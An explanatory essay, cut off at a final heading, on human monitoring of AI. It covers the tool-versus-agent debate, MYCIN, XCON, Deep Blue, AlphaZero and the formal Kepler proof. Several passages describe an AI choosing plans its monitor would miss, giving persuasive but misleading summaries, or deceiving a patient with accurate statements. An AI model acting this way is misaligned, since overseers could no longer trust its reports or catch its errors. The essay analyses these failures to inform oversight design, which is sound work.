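# Can humans monitor a transparent AI, and can weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in a chain?

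## The 2012 dispute over tool AI and the claims it left to test

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what an AI system has worked out, or what it is about to do, and can reject it. This is easy when a person could have done the same work unaided, only more slowly. It becomes difficult when the system draws on more data than anyone can read, or reasons in a form that nobody can follow. There are two long-standing ideas for handling the difficult cases. One is to make the system *transparent*, which means building it so that people can read its internal steps and connect them to its output. The other is to have a weaker AI system that people already trust check the stronger one, and to repeat this as still stronger systems appear. This creates a *chain of overseers*, in which a weaker system checks each stronger one, down to a system that people can check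 themselves.

Both ideas came up in a dispute in 2011 and 2012 about the safest form for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual work of every kind at least as well as people can. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was arguing with people at or close to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Much of the argument took place on the discussion forum LessWrong. Neither side could test its claims because no AGI existed.

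### Google Maps and the two kinds of AI

Among other criticisms, Karnofsky (2012) argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A forum member reposted this objection separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic. It displays the best one on a map but does not drive the car, and a driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky added that Google Maps has no reason to trick the driver, because its behaviour is not all aimed at increasing a single quantity.

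In Karnofsky's general definition, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D. A *tool AI* then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions also score well. An *agent AI* carries out A. He argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what comes after it, they can have the software display the result instead of acting on it, and that nearly all existing software allowed this. Even Watson, the IBM program that had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with their scores. Karnofsky had an intuition that the same separation would be possible for general intelligence, but said he did not hold it with great confidence.

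He expected that a tool would give people "transparent views into the AGI's reasoning and predictions", and that they would have no reason to fear it was deliberately misleading them.

### The program Karnofsky sent to Tallinn

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who took the institute's worries seriously. Their exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*) started with a call and continued by email for about six weeks. Karnofsky's first sketch of a safe AGI had two lines, one to compute a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, and one to print it. Five days later he sent a fuller version, which runs as follows.

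1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the user's request into a scoring rule. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand a request about as well as a person does.
2. `foreach` starts a loop through a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. `prediction_function` takes one action, together with a fixed data set too large for any human to process, and forecasts the outcome.
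4. `utility_function` applies the scoring rule to that forecast.
5. An `if` statement compares the score with the best so far. If the new score is higher, the program stores it along with the action that earned it.
6. `report` displays the winning action once the loop has finished. Karnofsky imagined an interface like that of Google Maps, which would break the action into parts and show predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

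The program searches for the action *a* that maximizes *U*(*f*(*a*, D)), where *f* is the prediction function and *U* is the scoring rule, and then shows *a* to the user. Replacing `report` with an instruction to execute *a*, while leaving the other five steps unchanged, would make the program an agent.

Human monitoring of this system depends on step 6. The user does not watch the loop run and would learn little by trying. As written, the program keeps only the leading action and its score, so the report has to reconstruct anything else the user wants to know, including the rival actions that Karnofsky's 2012 definition calls for. Showing what would happen under different assumptions also requires calling the prediction function again. A mistake in that function would then affect the recommendation and the explanation in the same way, so a user who compared the two would find that they agreed.

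Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him, and Tallinn chose the prediction function. Karnofsky saw it as a plain calculation, modelled on the way people predict but run on better hardware. He pointed out that anyone who weighs several courses of action has to estimate their results without carrying them out. Tallinn replied that they had defined the program as an AGI and so had put all the difficulty inside one function. He asked what mechanism would rule out harmful side effects if somebody gave the system a really hard question. He also thought the arrangement was unstable, because somebody could attach a short "master" program that repeatedly asks the predictor which data to send to the internet to achieve some goal, and then sends it. Karnofsky accepted that this would probably be easy, but he was more afraid of a person using the tool to take over the world.

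Tallinn and Karnofsky never agreed on how likely it was that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, have no side effects, and never be used to build another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability below 10 per cent, and on reflection probably below 1 per cent. He understood Karnofsky to put it above 99 per cent, and Karnofsky accepted that as close enough, though he would have worded it differently. Karnofsky thought their disagreement had more to do with philosophy and guesses about how people would behave than with computer science.

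Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, said more about the report itself than either man had. His *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) listed four components of the program that nobody had explained: how it understands the user, how it models the world, how it finds a plan, and how it explains the plan. He noted that even Google Maps does not examine every route. It uses search shortcuts, and a general planner would need far more of them, so its answer would depend partly on which plans the search happened to reach. A person reading the report would not see a good plan that the search had missed. Yudkowsky also thought the plan would be hard to explain, since the honest answer to why a chess computer prefers a move is a search tree with billions of branches.

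Requiring the program to make itself understood does not solve the problem, because the user's state of mind then becomes part of what the program optimises. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum member in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program answers, with near-perfect reliability, that the patient will soon die of it. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone and the cost of treatment is zero. The program's answer would pass a check for accuracy, because every statement in it is accurate.

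### Armstrong's objection: people judge the summary

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong based his case on the same final step. He assumed a superintelligent tool with no aims except those its users give it. If asked to prevent human suffering, the tool might offer one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases, and people would pick the second. Being able to choose is the attraction of a tool, and it would be a considerable advantage if real plans came in this form.

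Armstrong did not expect people to understand a tool AI's plans. An efficient plan would consist of instructions such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and writing to a certain politician, or perhaps only of commands to type. Nobody could tell from the instructions what they would lead to, so people would have to rely on the system's summary. Safety would then depend on the rule the system used to decide what makes a good summary.

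He considered several rules for what counts as a good summary of a plan. If a summary is good when people in the future would agree that it was, a plan to kill everyone could carry the label "cure all humans", depending on how the programmers had defined agreement. So could a plan to rewire people's minds until they approve. An objective definition, one that makes no reference to human reactions, would have to mention everything that matters to people, and a plan could sacrifice anything the definition left out.

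Armstrong argued that people can compare a summary with a plan only if they understand the plan, in which case they would hardly need the summary. This limits the obvious way to find a good rule for summarizing, which is to have the system produce many summaries and let people choose among them. Practice on small problems, where people know the right answer, would help up to a point but would not guarantee accuracy on plans that affect humanity's future. That leaves spot-checking, which Armstrong thought was better than letting an agent loose but not much of a security measure. He concluded that a tool would be only slightly safer than an agent.

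The force of Armstrong's argument depends largely on an ambiguity in Karnofsky's third step, which a commenter on *Objection 2* noticed. The prediction function forecasts the outcome of an action, which could mean either what would happen if people carried out the action or what would happen if the program displayed it on the screen. On the first reading, the user's reaction doesn't affect the score, and Karnofsky is right that nothing pushes the program towards deception. On the second, a plan that users would reject scores badly because it achieves nothing, while a plan with a persuasive description scores well. Participants in the thread under Armstrong's essay drew the same distinction. One thought that a tool only has to report correctly which plans would give high values of P, and another answered that this holds as long as P does not depend on how the operators respond to seeing the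 plan. Armstrong's argument is strong against a program that predicts the effects of displaying a plan. For a program that predicts the effects of carrying one out, the argument still shows that people may be unable to check a summary, though the errors they miss would be accidents.

### The reply under Armstrong's essay

Armstrong assumed that people see only a plan and its summary, not the reasoning in between. One reader challenged that assumption in a reply beneath the essay. The reader suspected that Karnofsky had in mind a transparent system much less powerful than Armstrong's, whereas Armstrong's objection depended on long chains of inference hidden from the operators. The reader then made three claims.

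1. Many AI systems hold their knowledge in a form that people can read. People can therefore follow how such a system infers and plans, and can debug it.
2. Monitoring may become harder in proportion as a system becomes more complex and thinks faster, but it does not clearly become impossible.
3. Where people can no longer keep up, lesser AIs can bridge the gap. People monitor the first AI, the first monitors the second, and so on upwards.

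The remark about readable knowledge was true of one tradition in AI, in which programmers wrote facts and rules as symbols. Other people in the thread on *Tools versus agents* doubted that it described the programs then in common use. One defended transparency with the example of a spam filter, whose designers know why the method works and what to adjust, even though nobody can make sense of all the numbers it attaches to individual words. Another answered that most methods were more opaque than that. Researchers understand well how a support vector machine, a more accurate kind of classifier, finds a solution, but the solution can be a boundary between categories too complicated for anyone to picture. A person who wants to check a particular answer therefore needs to know what the program has learned, and knowing how it learns doesn't help. The reply also suggested that people could record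 and read the inner monologue of designs based on the human brain, which assumes that the thinking happens in the monologue.

The claim about difficulty did not specify how fast the effort of monitoring grows with complexity. If it grows in proportion, a bigger budget may be enough. If it grows faster, there is some point beyond which people can read only a sample. A transparent record is also not always *surveyable*, meaning short enough for a person to read and grasp as a whole. Karnofsky's program is surveyable because it fits on half a page. Now suppose that it logs every action it considers, with the predicted outcome and the score, and that the log contains a billion actions. Each entry is readable, but someone reading one per second nonstop would need more than thirty years to finish. A reader who samples the log can confirm that individual entries are in order without learning whether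 the search as a whole made sense.

The chain proposal, a version of which Armstrong also sketched, is the boldest of the three, but it takes up only one sentence of the reply. It does not specify how much weaker an overseer can be than the system it oversees. This difference in general ability is the *capability gap*, and each such pair of systems is one *link* of the chain. A link is useful only if the weaker system catches enough of what goes wrong in the stronger one, and if the people at the bottom learn of it in a form they can understand. The second condition brings back Armstrong's problem, because these people again receive a summary of what happens several links up.

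### Why the question outlived the distinction

The reply conceded that people could make agents transparent too. This point has come to matter more than the reply's author probably expected, because tools did not remain the usual form of strong AI. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen illustrates the commercial pressure with financial trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, no improvement to the software can more than double the speed of the process, so firms that remove the overseer gain an advantage over firms that do not. Branwen adds that people check a tool less as they come to trust it, so human approval can become a formality while the system is still officially a tool. Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that for many goals, the best plan a tool could propose is for somebody to turn it into an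 agent.

Most of the strongest systems now write and run code, search the web and operate other software on a user's behalf. People need to read their reasoning as much as they did a tool's, but the time available to do so has changed. A tool shows its plan and waits for a person, whereas an agent waits only if somebody has built in a pause. Without one, people have to check its work while it is acting or afterwards.

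### What a monitor gets wrong

A *monitor* is a person or program that examines another system's reasoning or actions and flags what looks wrong. Its *miss rate* is the share of bad cases it lets through, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good cases it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, because accuracy alone is a poor measure when bad cases are rare.

Suppose that a system takes 10,010 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that never flags anything is right 99.9 per cent of the time but catches none of the harmful actions. A monitor with a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would, on average, catch 9 of the harmful actions and also flag 100 harmless ones.

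| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The monitor raises 109 flags, of which 9, or about one in twelve, are correct. Somebody has to review all 109, and after a run of false alarms that person may well start approving flagged actions without checking them. In general, if *b* is the share of cases that are bad, *m* the miss rate and *f* (here no longer the prediction function) the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are correct is *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]. When *b* is very small, the false-alarm rate dominates the result. The owner can make the monitor less sensitive, which reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions past. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent and the miss rate rose to 40 per cent, there would be only 16 flags to review, but 4 harmful actions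 would get past instead of 1.

These figures assume that the harmful actions turn up regardless of what the monitor can detect. Armstrong's worry is that they may not. A planner might generate 20 harmful plans, predict which of them the monitor would flag, and propose one that it would not. If the monitor catches each plan with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, it catches all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. The planner therefore has at least one plan that would escape detection about 88 per cent of the time, although the miss rate for a single plan is still 10 per cent. Karnofsky's loop would make the same selection if its prediction function took account of how people respond to the report, and its code would look the same.

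## MYCIN and XCON: programs whose rules could be read

The reader who answered Armstrong claimed that many AI systems hold their knowledge in a form that people can read. The claim fits expert systems best. An expert system gives advice in a narrow field by applying if-then rules, which programmers write with the help of specialists. Researchers built the best-known examples in the 1970s and 1980s, long before neural networks, which have no written rules, became the usual form of AI.

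MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University, and XCON, which a computer manufacturer used to check its orders, were tools in Karnofsky's sense. MYCIN recommended drugs and left the prescription to a doctor. XCON corrected orders and drew diagrams of the computers to be built.

### How MYCIN worked backwards from its goal

The Stanford group began work on MYCIN in 1972. The program advised on bacterial infections of the blood, and later on meningitis. It worked out which organisms were probably making the patient ill and recommended drugs against them, often before the laboratory had identified anything. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, described a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500.

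Each rule has a list of conditions and one or more conclusions. Rule 037, lightly reworded, is typical:

- **If** the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), and
- it is rod-shaped, and
- it can grow with or without oxygen, and
- the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,
- **then** there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

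The numbers are certainty factors, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each shows how strongly the specialist would believe the rule's conclusion if every condition were certain. Usually some conditions are uncertain, and the program then gives the rule's premise the certainty of its weakest condition. In one of Shortliffe's examples, three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 give the premise a certainty of 0.6, which the program combines with the rule's own certainty factor.

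MYCIN applied its rules by *backward chaining*, which means starting from the question to be settled and looking for rules that could settle it. A consultation began like this:

1. The program tries to apply Rule 092, its goal rule, which recommends drugs if some organism requires treatment. It therefore has to find out whether there is such an organism.
2. It looks up the rules that draw conclusions on this point. According to Rule 090, an organism associated with significant disease requires treatment.
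3. Five other rules help to decide whether an organism is significant. According to Rule 038, it probably is if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
4. No rule can infer which part of the body a sample came from, so the program asks the doctor.
5. The answer goes back up the chain. If all the conditions of a rule hold, the program records its conclusion, and otherwise it drops the rule.

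MYCIN put this chain together as it ran. For each medical attribute, such as an organism's shape, it kept a list of the rules that could determine that attribute. When a specialist added a rule, MYCIN put it on the right list and from then on used it wherever it applied. Shortliffe chose this design so that people could add and change rules one at a time, without specifying how each one connected to the rest.

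### Asking WHY and HOW

A doctor could interrupt the consultation to ask MYCIN for its reasons. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example. MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY instead of answering. MYCIN displayed Rule 037, listing the three conditions it had already established separately from the fourth, which it was asking about. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved one level up in its reasoning. It needed the organism's family to identify the organism, and it displayed Rule 003, which connects the two.

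The HOW command worked in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to the rule or answer that supported it. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027, which had given that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and had given 0.2 to the alternative, that the organism grew only without oxygen. The doctor then asked how it had established the result of the staining test. MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

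The program produced these answers by translating the rules it had actually run. The programmers had built all the rules from about 60 basic elements and written an English template for each element, so the program could translate any rule, including one that a specialist had added the day before. Unlike the program Karnofsky sketched, it also kept a record of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, and noted why a rule had failed. A doctor could therefore ask why it had ruled out a particular organism.

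The explanation routines behind these commands did not read the code of the interpreter, the part of the program that selects and applies rules. Programmers wrote each routine from their own knowledge of how the interpreter behaved. If they had misunderstood it, the explanations would have been wrong, and asking HOW would not have revealed the error.

### Following a mistake back to a missing rule

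Explanations are useful for monitoring if they help somebody find a fault. Randall Davis, a member of the Stanford group, wrote a program called TEIRESIAS for this purpose. His *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) reproduces a session from December 1975 in which he seems to have played the doctor himself.

MYCIN had named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The doctor replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two others, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a form of *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS started with *Pseudomonas* and displayed Rule 184, which had produced that answer. One of the rule's conditions is that the organism's family is unknown. The doctor said the rule was correct but this condition should have been false, because MYCIN should have recognised the family as Enterobacteriaceae.

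TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that might have led to that conclusion and marked the condition on which each had failed. The doctor agreed that both rules were correct and that neither applied to this patient. The only remaining explanation was a missing rule, so the doctor typed one in. TEIRESIAS at first wrongly translated its two conditions into four, and the doctor corrected the translation. The program also flagged that similar rules usually included where the organism had entered the body, and the doctor accepted an extra condition about this, which produced Rule 383.

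When TEIRESIAS ran the consultation again, all three errors were gone. The organism's family was now known, so Rule 184 failed and *Pseudomonas* disappeared. Another rule, which required the family and had failed before, now succeeded and added the two missing organisms.

This shows that a person who understood medicine but had only a rough idea of how the program worked could find a fault by answering questions about medicine. But it was a demonstration rather than a test, because Davis created the fault by deleting a rule, and he chose that rule because restoring it would show many of TEIRESIAS's abilities. The method also requires a doctor who can already tell that the conclusion is wrong and can say what the program should have concluded at each step. Davis assumed, too, that the interpreter had no faults. The doctor could report that the result was wrong even though every step looked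 right, but only as a last resort.

### The blind test of MYCIN's advice

A program that people can read is of little use if its advice is poor. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know the program's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

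Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. They rated a prescription acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
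|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers taken together, but MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to rank prescribers that close. The judges also disagreed with one another. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone. Four judges would have done the same, and the other four wanted a second drug as well.

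The result shows that a program with readable rules could match specialists in a narrow field. The judges saw only prescriptions and never used WHY or HOW, so the study did not measure how well a doctor could monitor MYCIN, including how often a doctor who read its reasoning would trust it when it was wrong.

### What the printed rules left out

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, later tried to use its rules to teach medical students and found that the rules explained much less than he had expected. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he argued that they left out the knowledge of disease that justified them and the structure and strategy behind them. Stating this knowledge explicitly would make the system easier to understand and modify.

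The order of the conditions in a rule is an example of hidden strategy. According to Shortliffe, people writing new rules generally put conditions about the most widely used attributes first, so that an unsuitable rule would fail early. Once a condition failed, the program skipped the later ones, and the doctor never saw the questions they would have led to. The order therefore affected the consultation, but a doctor reading the rule in English would have seen only a list of medical facts joined by "and".

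The reasons for a rule could also be lost. Davis reported that MYCIN's experts were sometimes astonished by an old rule that seemed to make very little sense. TEIRESIAS therefore required anyone who added or changed a rule to type in the reason, which it stored with the author's name and the date. Clancey recalled that in the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He came to think the printout showed only how the project had represented what three of its doctors knew.

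### XCON and the cost of changing a rule

MYCIN was a research project, but a factory depended on XCON, originally named R1. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a large American computer manufacturer, sold its VAX-11 machines as collections of parts that had to fit together. McDermott (1981) explained in *R1* that the program took a customer's order, worked out which parts were missing or needed replacing, and drew diagrams of how to arrange the 90 or so components of a typical system. DEC's manufacturing staff had used it regularly since January 1980.

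XCON worked forwards. At each step its interpreter found the rules whose conditions matched the partly finished configuration and applied one of them. The resulting change could alter which rules matched next. McDermott reported that XCON needed little search, because its rules contained enough knowledge to determine what to do at each point. A record of how it configured an order would therefore have been much easier to follow than a record of a program that tried and abandoned thousands of arrangements.

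XCON's rules were hard to keep up to date. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which is about a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. The product knowledge had also become too complex for one person to maintain, so the project divided the rules into modules to let maintainers specialise.

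So many edits would be laborious even if no rule affected any other. But besides hiring people to make them, DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and began writing XCON's successor in it. This suggests that the way the rules were organised was part of the problem.

### Why legible rules can still surprise their authors

Adding Rule 383, which repaired MYCIN in Davis's session, removed *Pseudomonas* from the diagnosis and added *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, although the rule mentions none of them. A doctor who read only the new rule could have judged whether it was good medicine but could not have foreseen these effects, because they depended on how other rules used the organism's family. Davis did not try to make TEIRESIAS predict them either. He wrote that the effect of a new rule on a consultation could be worked out so rarely that it took less effort to run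 the consultation again.

The time needed to read rules grows roughly in proportion to their number, so 6,200 rules take about 31 times as long to read as 200. This fits the earlier reply to Armstrong, which supposed that monitoring might become harder in proportion to a system's complexity. But the number of pairs of rules grows much faster, from 19,900 among 200 rules to about 19.2 million among 6,200, nearly a thousand times as many. The rules in most pairs have nothing in common and cannot affect each other, and dividing the rules into modules reduces the number of pairs that can interact. But a maintainer still has to know which pairs matter, and some effects depend on three or more rules.

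Because the rules had a regular form, programs could check them too. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes a program that detected several common errors in the rules of ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer treatment. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* presents a similar program, CHECK, which looks for rules that contradict or duplicate one another, rules that a more general rule makes unnecessary, and chains of rules that lead back to their starting point.

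Such checks cover more pairs of rules than a person could, but they look for faults in how the written rules fit together. Rules 184 and 383 have no such fault. One applies when the organism's family is unknown and the other helps to determine the family, so they are consistent, and both are correct as far as the doctor could tell. Their combined effect depends on the patient, and TEIRESIAS's rerun covered only one patient.

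## Deep Blue's search tree and machine-made proofs: reasoning too long to read

MYCIN's reasoning about a patient ran through a few layers of rules, so a doctor who kept typing WHY soon reached the top layer. Other programs take so many steps to reach an answer that their records, even if transparent, are not surveyable, meaning that nobody could read every step, however simple each one is.

Yudkowsky gave two examples of this problem in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. One was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The search tree behind one of its moves had billions of branches, each ending in a position that the program scored with a formula.

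Deep Blue is usually said to have searched about 200 million positions a second. At that rate, it would search 36 billion positions in three minutes, roughly the time available for a tournament move. A person who read one position a second without sleeping would need about 1,140 years to read all the positions behind a single move. A thousand people could share the work and finish in a little over a year, but each would see only a thousandth of the search tree, and the choice of move depends on comparing its branches.

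In the other example, a system predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. The protein is a long chain that has to fold into the right shape to work, and people cannot confirm for themselves that it will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky expected that users would have to take answer after answer on faith.

They might avoid this by learning the ideas behind the reasoning, by testing the answer, or by having a simple program check every step.

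### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess players explain a move by mentioning a few ideas, such as a lack of space or an exposed king, rather than by listing positions. These ideas stand in for most of the calculation. A machine's reasoning can be compressed like this only if it matches ideas that people have or can learn.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a good test because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program combines this with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) could detect many human chess concepts in the network's activity.

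In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method to look for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have.

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions probably depended on something the program had learned late in its training.
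2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They represented a concept as a list of numbers *v*, and the network's internal activity after *t* moves as another list, *z*<sub>t</sub>. They then searched for the simplest *v* for which the product *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub> was at least as high on the chosen line as on the rejected ones at every step. If AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they reversed the comparison.
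3. They tested whether a concept could be taught by training an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and then giving it new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They compared how well patterns from human games and patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce each remaining concept. They dropped the concepts that AlphaZero's games did not reproduce better, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

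Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidate concepts survived. Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of them to four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023 preprint) names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player attempted about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

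| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four players. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from a general willingness to look for strange moves. A comparison group taught with unrelated positions would have helped to show how much.

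Even if the whole improvement was real learning, it would not make the grandmasters good monitors. After the lessons, they still chose a different move from AlphaZero in 27 of 51 puzzles. If they had flagged every move they would not have played, they would have flagged AlphaZero's move in more than half of the puzzles. All of those flags would have been false alarms if AlphaZero's moves were the best available.

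Knowing the idea behind a move also doesn't show that the move is sound. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreated to e3. The detour made it possible to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The sacrifice leaves White better off if Black's pawn is on h6, but White is lost if it isn't. A short explanation, such as "give up the queen for a long-term advantage", fits both cases, so someone who understands it still has to calculate whether the sacrifice works in this position.

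### Testing the answer instead of the reasoning

A laboratory can check a protein's predicted shape by making the protein and measuring it, so nobody has to follow the reasoning behind the prediction.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Yudkowsky mentioned Rubik's Cube, for which researchers needed about 30 years to develop a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A child can check one of its solutions by making the turns. But this doesn't rule out a shorter solution, and Yudkowsky noted that nobody could yet compute the shortest one for every position. Similarly, a successful test shows that a plan works, but a better one may exist.

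A test also covers only what it measures. A protein with the predicted shape may fail to cure cancer or may damage healthy tissue, so doctors would still need to try it on patients. Detecting rare failures takes many tests. A system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row, so 300 straight passes only make a failure rate above 1 per cent unlikely. Those passes are also a guide to later answers only if the later answers resemble the tested ones. Armstrong raised this objection to relying on practice with small problems.

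The biggest limitation is that people must be able to run the test before they commit. They can make a protein in a test tube and throw it away. If a system proposes reforming a country's banks, people can try parts of the reform, but the only complete test is to carry it out.

### How a simple program checks a complicated one

In mathematics, people can check the reasoning itself without reading it. They can write a proof in a formal language, in enough detail for a program to confirm every step. Programs that help people write and check such proofs are called *proof assistants*.

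One of them, HOL Light, has a core, called the kernel, of a few hundred lines of code. It contains ten basic rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. For example, one rule takes the theorems *s* = *t* and *t* = *u* and produces the theorem *s* = *u*. To apply it, the kernel only has to check that *t* is the same in both theorems.

The rest of HOL Light can be as complicated as its users like, because only the kernel can create something that the system treats as a theorem. Other programs may search for a proof by trial and error, or by methods that nobody understands, but the kernel rejects any invalid step they propose. A fault in these programs can therefore waste time, but it cannot get a false statement accepted as a theorem.

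Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give an example that shows how much easier the checking can be. The task is to prove that no numbers *x* and *y* satisfy all of these conditions:

- *x* − 1.42*y* ≤ 3.15
- *x* + *y* ≤ 6
- *x* is between 5 and 10, and *y* is between 0 and 10.

An outside program searches for multipliers that expose a contradiction. In a slightly simplified version of the example, it finds 0.704 for the first condition and 1 for the second. The checker multiplies the conditions by these numbers and adds the results, which gives 1.704*x* + 0.00032*y* ≤ 8.2176. But *x* is at least 5 and *y* is at least 0, so the left side is at least 8.52, and the conditions contradict each other. Nobody needs to trust the outside program, because the check doesn't depend on how it found 0.704, and the contradiction would not have appeared if the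 number had been wrong.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, the astronomer Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs, which fills about 74 per cent of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long mathematical text with extensive computer calculation.

In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that a journal assigned twelve referees to the proof he and Ferguson had submitted, and that they worked for years until they "became exhausted and quit". The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission. The referees checked many claims and found each one essentially correct, which convinced them that the approach was right. But they could not certify the whole proof, because it was too hard for people to check every step reliably.

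Hales responded by starting a project to produce a formal proof. He announced it in 2003, and a large international group completed it in 2014. The project took about 20 years of work in total, and the proof scripts run to about half a million lines. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours. The longest calculation, which proves more than 23,000 inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours. A second run at another university gave identical results.

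Besides increasing confidence in the theorem, the formal proof led the team to correct hundreds of small errors and a more serious one in the hardest part of the original text. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) gives the repair for the serious error. The team also found a bug in one of the original programs. It had not affected the result in 1998, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two cases. The referees had checked a sample of claims, which gave the right verdict on the theorem but left mistakes in the argument.

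The team rewrote the 1998 argument to make it easier to formalize, so the formal proof does not certify the original version. The team also proved one major part in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, then translated the statement by hand and entered it in HOL Light as an assumption. No program checked this translation, and Hales calls it the weakest link in the project. The proofs on both sides of the translation are secure, but a person has to confirm that the two statements mean the same thing.

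### The 722 manuscripts from OpenAI

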